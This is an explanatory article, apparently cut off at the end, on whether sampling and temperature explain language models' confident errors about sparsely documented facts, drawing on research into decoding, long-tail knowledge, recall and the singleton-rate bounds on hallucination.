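# Do sampling and temperature explain why language models are confidently wrong about sparsely documented topics?

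## How does a language model choose its next word, and what does temperature change?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, after which it can continue any text, including a user's question, in a way that resembles those documents. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They are fairly dependable on topics that thousands of documents describe, but on a minor painter, a small village or a forgotten court case they can give a wrong name or date in the same fluent prose. Researchers call such a plausible false statement a hallucination.

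A common explanation attributes confident wrong answers to how the text is generated. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors the more probable pieces, with lower temperatures favoring them more. The strong version of this explanation holds that a wrong answer is an unlucky pick, which a lower temperature would prevent. The weak version holds that the randomness hardly matters, because the model continues a text with what is probable, which is not always true.

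Some research supports the strong version. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists "inherent sampling randomness" among the sources of false output and states that always choosing the most likely token minimizes the risk. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) also links high temperatures to unfactual text. The reasoning, which already appears in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), is that a higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the model chooses unlikely tokens more often. Guides accordingly tell users to set the temperature low for facts and high for poems, but *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they rarely offer evidence for this advice.

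Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, however, do not count temperature as a remedy for hallucination. They argue that a lower setting makes a model's output more repeatable but cannot repair a missing or mistaken association inside the model. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists low temperature among the settings that can increase hallucination, because it concentrates probability on whatever associations the model learned in training. One survey therefore recommends roughly what another warns against, and the arithmetic of choosing a single word explains how both can seem right.

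### One step of generation

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. The tokens it receives as input at a given moment are its context, which consists of the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and the part of the answer already written.

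Suppose a user asks where a little-known painter, invented for this example, was born, and the model has written "She was born in" so far. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes what happens next. The network turns the whole context into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It also has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, fixed after training. For each token, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant specific to that token. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that is high when the two vectors point the same way. Suppose Lyon gets a logit of 2.00, Lille 1.49 and Nantes 1.08, and every other token scores too low to matter.

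Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total. Here the three results are 7.39, 4.44 and 2.94, the total is 14.77, and the probabilities are 0.50 for Lyon, 0.30 for Lille and 0.20 for Nantes.

Chance enters only at this step, when the software generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 selects Lyon, a number from 0.50 up to 0.80 selects Lille, and anything higher selects Nantes. The software adds the selected token to the context and repeats the calculation for the next one, until the model produces an end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit.

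The network's calculation involves no randomness. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same context yields the same probabilities as long as the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. The probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 therefore reflect whatever the model has or has not learned about the painter before a token is drawn. In ordinary generation, the model does not revise a token after it is drawn. If the draw picks Lille, the model scores the next token for a text in which she was born in Lille, and the rest of the answer will tend to fit, perhaps by mentioning a local art school.

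### Temperature

Temperature, written T, enters between the logits and the softmax. The software first divides every logit by T, so that the probability of token i becomes

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's logit, exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the division changes nothing and the draw follows the model's own probabilities. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) gives the usual range as 0 to 2.

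Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which is easier to work out in examples. At T = 0.5, this means squaring each probability, so 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These total 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the new probabilities. At T = 2, it means taking square roots before rescaling.

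| Temperature | Lyon | Lille | Nantes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

(Rounding makes the row for T = 0.5 add up to 1.01.) Lyon leads in every row, with Lille second. Temperature changes the size of the lead but never the order of the candidates, because dividing by a positive number leaves the larger logit larger.

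Whether a lower temperature helps therefore depends on where the painter was born. If it was Lyon, the model is wrong half the time at T = 1, about a third of the time at T = 0.5, and almost never near zero. These are errors from the draw, because the model's most probable answer is right but another is sampled. If it was Lille, going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 cuts the chance of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.24, and near zero the model answers Lyon practically every time. This is an error in the distribution, because the most probable answer is itself wrong, and a higher temperature makes the correct answer slightly more likely. The strong version of the explanation assumes that most errors come from the draw. For facts that few documents state, that is far from obvious, and only experiments that vary the temperature can settle it.

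A low temperature also hides a warning sign from the user. Someone who asks the question five times at T = 1 will probably see more than one town and grow suspicious. At T = 0.1 they will get Lyon every time, and the answer will look settled even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same. A single answer also doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. "She was born in Lyon" reads the same whether the model gave Lyon a probability of 0.50 or 0.99. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, illustrate this with a model that chooses between two brands of nappies and always outputs the likelier one. If a price cut raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, the output changes from Huggies to Pampers. If the cut raises it from 0.01 to 0.49, a far bigger change, the output is still Huggies.

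### Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p

As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead picks the most likely token at every step, a method called greedy decoding.

Randomness can cause mistakes, but it also helps keep a model from repeating itself. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They first used beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that looks for high-probability text by keeping several promising continuations at once. The model wrote a sensible opening and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they drew tokens from the full distribution instead, the text drifted into gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

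"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" blames gibberish in sampled text on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together carry too much probability. If the tail holds 2% of the probability, a 200-token passage will include about four tokens from it, and each becomes part of the context for everything after it. Lowering the temperature reduces the tail's share but makes the text more repetitive.

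An existing remedy, top-k sampling, keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. A fixed k can be too small in one context and too large in another. Hundreds of places could reasonably follow "She was born in", and a small k excludes most of them. There is hardly any choice after "the United States of", so a large k admits implausible tokens, and rescaling then raises their probability. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The size of this set varies with the context, and might be one token at one step and a thousand at the next. With p = 0.7, top-p sampling keeps Lyon and Lille in the example, since together they hold 0.80, and drops Nantes. Rescaling then gives Lyon a probability of 0.625 and Lille 0.375.

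Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such cuts work. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, they proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the language the model imitates. Lyon, Lille and Nantes would all meet that standard, because each is usable language even when it is the wrong town. Holtzman and colleagues traced a real harm to random draws, but that harm was incoherence, which any reader notices. A wrong town in a well-formed sentence is a different problem, because it need not come from the tail.

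Users of several current models can no longer adjust these settings freely. According to the cloud provider AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, that model, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and does not support top-k. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports, citing Google's migration guide, that the temperature setting has no effect in two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Even if the strong version were correct, people who use those models could not apply its remedy.

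### From tokens to whole answers

So far the answer has been a single token, but most answers are longer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.35.

Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable answer. On a different birthplace question, for example, the model might give the first token "San" a probability of 0.60 and "Las" 0.40. After "San", the probability splits between Diego (0.40), Antonio (0.35) and José (0.25). After "Las", Vegas gets 0.95. Multiplying these probabilities gives San Diego 0.24, San Antonio 0.21, San José 0.15 and Las Vegas 0.38. Greedy decoding picks "San" and then "Diego", even though Las Vegas is the most probable answer.

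A lower temperature does not help here either. At T = 0.5, the probability of "San" rises to 0.69, and that of Las Vegas falls from 0.38 to 0.31. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that lowering the temperature is the same as sharpening the distribution over complete texts. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution at each step separately, without accounting for how probable the continuations of each token are. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers, by squaring their probabilities and rescaling, would raise Las Vegas to 0.54.

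Doing that for real text is hard because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10 to the power 94 sequences of twenty tokens. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating part of a draft and accepting or rejecting each revision according to its relative probability. On problems in mathematics, coding and science, models using this method performed nearly as well as models given further training with rewards, and sometimes better. The sampling method can therefore matter a good deal for reasoning. The gain is less certain for rare facts, because the most probable complete answer may still be false.

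One answer can also take several forms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives "Ireland" 0.45 as someone's country of birth, "Britain" 0.30 and "the UK" 0.25. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) produces "Ireland", although the two wordings of the other answer total 0.55. A wrong answer at temperature 0 therefore doesn't quite prove that the model's probabilities favoured the wrong fact.

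### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet commercial servers often give different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which correctly give his birthplace.

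The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The last digits of the logits for one user's question therefore change with how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts came out the same.

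Shifts this small can change the top token only when two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's top tokens when it ran a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other, which makes the leader at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Such changes add up over a long text. On school mathematics problems, more than half of the generated answers differed somewhere before the researchers applied their remedy. So if two towns are practically tied for the painter's birthplace, a user may get one today and the other tomorrow, even at temperature 0. These shifts will not produce a right answer that is well behind in second place.

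### Where the probabilities come from

All of these procedures start from the logits, which training determines. Developers train a base model only to predict text. Freeman and colleagues note that this training rewards statistically probable continuations and does not check whether any particular statement is correct. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, which changes the probabilities again. Karan and Du describe a continuing debate over whether the reward-based part teaches new abilities or mainly raises the probability of outputs the base model already favoured. To the extent that it does the latter, an assistant at T = 1 may already behave somewhat like its base model at a lower temperature.

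How far to trust these probabilities depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Across all the questions where a well-calibrated model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.50, that answer is right about half the time. Softmax does not ensure calibration. It turns any set of logits into probabilities that add up to 1, even if the model's training data never mentioned the painter.

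## What has a model learned about a fact that few documents mention?

A birth year shows the problem more clearly than a birthplace because the wrong answers are close to the right one. Suppose a user asks when an obscure organ builder, also invented for this example, was born. The model gives each token of "He was born in" a probability close to 1. For the year, which the example treats as a single token, it assigns probabilities of 0.24 to 1871, 0.18 to 1868, 0.14 to 1874, and 0.44 to all other years combined. The right year is 1868, so greedy decoding, which always produces 1871, is always wrong, and sampling at T = 1 is right in 18% of answers. For a famous composer, the same model gives the right year a probability of 0.96.

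### Why the sentence is easier to learn than the year

For each token in training, a model receives a penalty called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.96 gives a loss of 0.04, and a probability of 0.18 gives a loss of 1.71. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. The model can learn from millions of biographies that a year can follow "He was born in", but it can learn that the organ builder was born in 1868 only from the few documents about him. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that how much a fact changes the parameters is, on average, proportional to how often the fact appears, and that updates from more common text can overwrite those changes.

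If a model cannot distinguish the organ builder from other craftsmen of his time, it minimizes its loss by giving each birth year a probability equal to the share of those craftsmen born that year. These probabilities contain no information specific to him, but they still produce a normal sentence.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this stage in small models trained on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. To measure knowledge rather than memorized wording, they measured the loss only on the attribute values, in sentences the model had not seen about that person. The models quickly learned how common each value was in the population. Their loss then stopped falling at the level of an ideal model that has learned these frequencies but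 nothing about any individual. The models began to link values to names only after this plateau.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. One explanation is that a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the date belongs to the name. When the researchers made some people much more common than others, the models left the plateau sooner but took longer to learn facts about the rarest people. Real training data is extremely uneven in this way.

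### Counting the documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how much the number of documents matters for real models. They ran an entity linker, a program that recognizes mentions of people, places and things and matches each to a database entry, over 2.1 terabytes of text. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, because not every such document helps answer the question. When the researchers read one for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

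The effect was still large. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the errors. The questions about rarely mentioned facts were also not harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

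To test whether the documents made the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had, took 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that many documents had originally covered. It barely changed on questions that few had covered, because the model had done badly on those even with the documents in place.

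They also tried adding the Wikipedia passage containing the answer to the prompt. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts, and the usual pattern reversed, so that models scored best on the rarest facts. A more realistic version used a standard search program, which picked three paragraphs and did not always find the answer. This still improved accuracy however many documents mentioned the fact, and rare facts again gained most. The models could read a rare fact in the prompt and repeat it, so the problem was either what training had stored in their parameters or how well they could retrieve it.

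Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern using a measure that is easier to collect, the monthly Wikipedia page views for the subject of a question. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 with the least-viewed subjects, two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger size mostly helped with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also improved on rare facts, but slowly. They extended their trend line and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

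Newer studies with better access to training data confirm the link with frequency. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a model with public training data, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones, and that supplying documents made its accuracy depend less on frequency. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities more precisely than a text search can, also finds that models recall frequent facts better. Its results suggest that when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

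### What larger models have changed

The quintillion-parameter estimate has not held up well. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions published in August 2026. They started from web pages that a common quality filter would have removed from training data, because facts on those pages are less likely to get extra exposure during training. They searched these pages for pairs that disagree about the same detail and had a language model write questions about it. They kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers, and human reviewers made the final check.

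The tested models saw only the question, along with an instruction to give every value they recalled and to admit it if they recalled none. Pan and colleagues counted an answer as failed recall if it contained neither documented value or added a wrong one. Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, failed on 81% of the questions. Its relative Qwen3.5-397B failed on 8.5%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 on between 2% and 2.4%. Kimi K3 has more than a trillion parameters, which is still very far from a quintillion. (Whether the temperature was 0 or 1 made little difference in the four models that the researchers compared.)

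These figures make rare facts look easier than they are. Every question has two conflicting documented answers, and a model needs to give only one to avoid a failure. The best model gave both only 52% of the time. Many questions also concern very famous people. One asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910, and only one of the 32 models failed on it. Failures were much more common for details of consumer products, averaging about 32% of questions. Failed recall also includes answers in which a model admitted that it did not know, so it is not a hallucination rate.

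ElephantBench still shows an effect of document counts. Most developers do not publish their training data, so Pan and colleagues used a public web collection as a stand-in and counted the documents that supported each answer. With the count for the less common answer held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in documents supporting the more common answer was associated with a drop of 10 percentage points in failed recall. Having more documents for the less common answer was associated with almost no change in failures, but with a rise of 15 points in the share of responses that gave both answers. The models tended to keep the majority version of a fact and lose the minority one. These are correlations in a substitute corpus, so the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues remains better evidence of cause.

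Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked more than 8,900 references against catalogues. Apart from the models that reason before answering, all ran at temperature 0. For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted

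quality = σ(α log M + β log S + γ)

where M is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Because the two logarithms add up, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. Size and frequency together accounted for 60% of the variation in quality.

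The proposed reason is that a network has to represent far more facts than it has independent dimensions. Their representations therefore overlap, and retrieving one fact also picks up interference from the others. With N dimensions, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N, so quadrupling N halves it. Repetition in the training data strengthens a fact's signal, and the model recalls the fact when this signal exceeds the interference. Smith and colleagues say that this account fits their data, but they don't claim that the data prove it. The account explains how a model can partly learn a fact, with enough signal to rank 1868 above most other years but not enough to rank it first.

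### Never learned, learned weakly, or stored but not recalled

The organ builder's 0.18 could have three different histories:

- **Never learned.** Training left no usable trace of his birth year, perhaps because no document gave it. The model falls back on what is typical of similar people.
- **Learned weakly.** Training raised the probability of 1868, but not enough to beat the alternatives reliably.
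- **Stored but not recalled.** The model would write 1868 if it were continuing the dictionary entry it saw in training, but it does not produce that year in reply to a user's question.

We cannot tell which history is the true one from the probabilities for a single question, because a model that had never learned the year could still produce peaks at 1871 and 1868 instead of spreading its probability thinly over the whole period. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their models began to learn facts about people in the training data, the models also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in it. These predictions were less confident than those for familiar people, but clearly more confident than the overall frequencies justified.

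In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of prompt to separate facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and either let it continue or added a question directly after the text. To check recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two followed the article's direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They drew eight answers per test at T = 1, and a model passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

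Small models lacked many of the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had neither stored nor otherwise worked out 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98%, but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where the model does worse on rare facts. "Popular" and "rare" mean facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages, and "thinking" means the model writes out intermediate text before it answers.

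| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

By these figures, the model could not directly recall about 40% of the rare facts, even though it had stored roughly six in seven of those. This differs from the view in 2022, when researchers mostly took failures on rare facts to mean that the model had not memorized them.

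The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions, including the reverse ones that models find harder. Still, even on questions that followed the article's own direction, GPT-5 recalled only 83% of the facts it had stored. A more serious limit is that every fact came from Wikipedia, which developers often repeat in training data. Even a large model may well never have learned about an organ builder who appears only in a parish history. The tests also have trouble distinguishing a weakly learned fact from a firmly stored one that the question fails to trigger, since a hundred words of the original article might be enough for the model to produce either.

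In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not directly recall, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning lets models recall simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable, but that a model's final answer is more likely to be wrong when it invents facts while reasoning.

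### How a stored fact becomes hard to reach

An older experiment suggests why a model is especially likely to have trouble using a memorized fact to answer questions when few documents mention it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught them to answer questions about half of those people. When each person had only one biography, the models could recite the text but answered almost none of the questions about the other half correctly. Making the model larger or training it longer did not help. Accuracy rose greatly when the training data described each person in several wordings, with the sentences in varying order.

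Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal states and found a likely reason. When the wording varied, a model attached the attributes to the person's name, so a question containing the name could retrieve them. With a single wording, it spread the attributes over the whole passage, making them hard to retrieve with a question that did not reproduce the passage. A famous composer's birth year appears in thousands of different sentences, while the organ builder's may appear in one, copied from site to site. Mixing questions and answers into the original training also helped. Models trained this way reached 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions they had never seen, even with one biography each.

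*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for unexpressed facts in three ordinary open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal state whether an answer was correct. On average, the classifier was 40% better, in relative terms, at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Nobody has shown that the same holds for the largest current models, which the study left out because of the cost.

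### How a better-known fact takes the probability

In one of their examples, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Since B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, even though the question included the word "Volvo". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, reproduced this kind of error under controlled conditions, using training data that contained no false statements. They trained models on pairs of statements that shared most of their wording but differed in a few tokens and in how they ended, with one statement in each pair between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. Given the beginning of the rarer statement, the models often produced the ending of the more common one. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio,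 so going from 2:1 to 4:1 added about as many errors as going from 50:1 to 100:1. It also rose when the distinguishing tokens made up a smaller part of the sentence.

The organ builder's case could work the same way. Suppose a better-known organ builder with the same surname was born in 1871. Questions about when either man was born contain "organ builder", the surname and "born", and differ only in the first name. If the model gives the first name too little weight, it processes a question about the obscure man almost as if it were about his namesake, and 1871 becomes the most likely answer, even though every document that contributed to that answer is accurate.

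Larger models made more such errors in these experiments, even though larger models do better on ElephantBench. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on artificial data full of competing pairs and recorded how often the models gave the common ending instead of the rare one. ElephantBench, by contrast, covers many kinds of facts, most of which may have no similar, more common fact to be confused with. A larger model can therefore recall more rare facts overall and still confuse the ones that closely resemble something common.

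On ordinary questions, how often models give a more common answer instead of the right one depends on the subject. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six older models, with greedy decoding, who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Across the three subjects, roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named a person or place better known than the right answer, measured by how many Wikipedia language editions cover it. In 20% to 40%, the wrong answer appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did, as a film's producer might. Both tendencies were strongest for basketball players, the subject the models knew least about. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces came from a small set of well-known cities, while the wrong directors it named were mostly different from film to film and typically less famous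 than the real ones.

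## Would a well-trained model still get rare facts wrong?

A larger network or more varied training text might fix many of the failures described so far. But Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a base model would still make false statements about rare facts even if every training document were true, the network were as large as it needed to be, and training worked as intended. One can estimate how often this would happen by counting the facts that appear only once in the training data.

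### Counting what appears only once

The counting method, called Good-Turing estimation, goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Many are about the same celebrities, but 200 are about people who appear only once. If we remove one statement at random and treat it as the next observation, there is a 20% chance that its subject doesn't appear in the other 999. The chance that a 1,001st statement concerns someone new is therefore also about 20%. The share of statements about people who appear only once is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate.

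Suppose people ask a model trained on this collection about birthdays, and the questions mention people as often as documents do. About 20% of the questions will concern someone the collection never mentions. If the model names a date for each of them, it has to guess among 365 dates, and 364 are wrong. Its expected error rate over all birthday questions is 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%, even if it has memorized every birthday in its data.

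A large enough model could learn the birthdays of all 200 people who appear once. The errors it cannot avoid are about people the collection missed, and the number who appear once indicates how many of those there are. The argument applies to the organ builder if no document gave his birthday. Any errors on facts that a model learned weakly or cannot recall are additional. The 20% is an average over famous and obscure people, and the error rate for those missing from the data is close to 100%.

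### Judging whether an output is valid

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived a more general result that also covers prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They compare writing a statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

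Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It labels a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and invalid otherwise. For any base model, Kalai and colleagues proved that

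error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the total probability the model assigns to false statements. The misclassification rate is the share of test items the model labels wrongly, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the organ builder's birthday is not in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. That label is correct for all the false items but none of the true ones, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 0.997. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 0.997.

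The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the model labels a false statement valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The test picks the statement with probability 1/(2|E|), so the statement adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model labels true statements invalid, it gives each of them very little probability. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold the same total probability as the documents do, so the probability missing from these true statements must go to false ones.

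The ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so the ratio is 1, and subtracting it leaves no useful lower bound on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues proved a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution. Computing it is like checking whether a forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matched the share of days on which it rained. A model can pass this check without having learned any of the facts, as the model that gives all 365 dates equal probability does.

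Ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If a model gives its highly rated statements too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down by a single factor and the rest up would reduce its loss. Kalai and colleagues showed that δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to that factor. So whenever δ is above zero, rescaling would improve the model's predictions, and a network flexible enough to do it should end up with a small δ.

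This kind of calibration measures how faithfully a model reproduces its documents, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that correctly answers every birthday question covered by its data and says "I don't know" to the rest would never mislead anyone. But if 20% of the answers in the source concern people missing from its data, the model replaces those answers with "I don't know". Its δ is then about 0.20, which is just enough to cancel the singleton rate and allow an error rate of zero.

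### The arbitrary-facts theorem

For rare facts, Kalai and colleagues turned the general formula into one that uses the singleton rate. Their theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed set of options and independently of all other answers. There is only one way to write each answer, and every training document gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". Under these assumptions, nothing a model learns about one person helps with another. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing answers as if someone picked them only after training had finished. With a probability of at least 99%,

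error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The term with N allows for chance in the sample. For 1,000 birthday statements it is about 2.4, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything in the example above, though the Good-Turing reasoning still gives a sensible estimate. For a billion statements it falls to 0.005, and a singleton rate of 20% then implies an error rate of at least 19%, minus δ.

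The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer in its data, and for any other question it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an option at random. This construction explains why adding "I don't know" to the training documents would not solve the problem. A base model would learn how often writers say they don't know something about a person, which has little to do with which facts the model lacks.

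### What the argument implies for sampling

The error rate in these formulas is how often a model errs when software samples from its unaltered distribution, at T = 1. Greedy decoding and low temperatures change that distribution, so the minimum error rate does not directly apply to them.

Greedy decoding would help if the prompt left the choice of subject open. Asked for anyone's birthday, the model would give the most common one in its data, perhaps Einstein's, and would be right because it had avoided obscure people. But a question about the organ builder fixes the subject. Under the theorem's assumptions, the right date is unrelated to anything in the model, so any rule for choosing a date succeeds once in 365 times on average, whatever the temperature. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it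 knew. It gave three different dates, none in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

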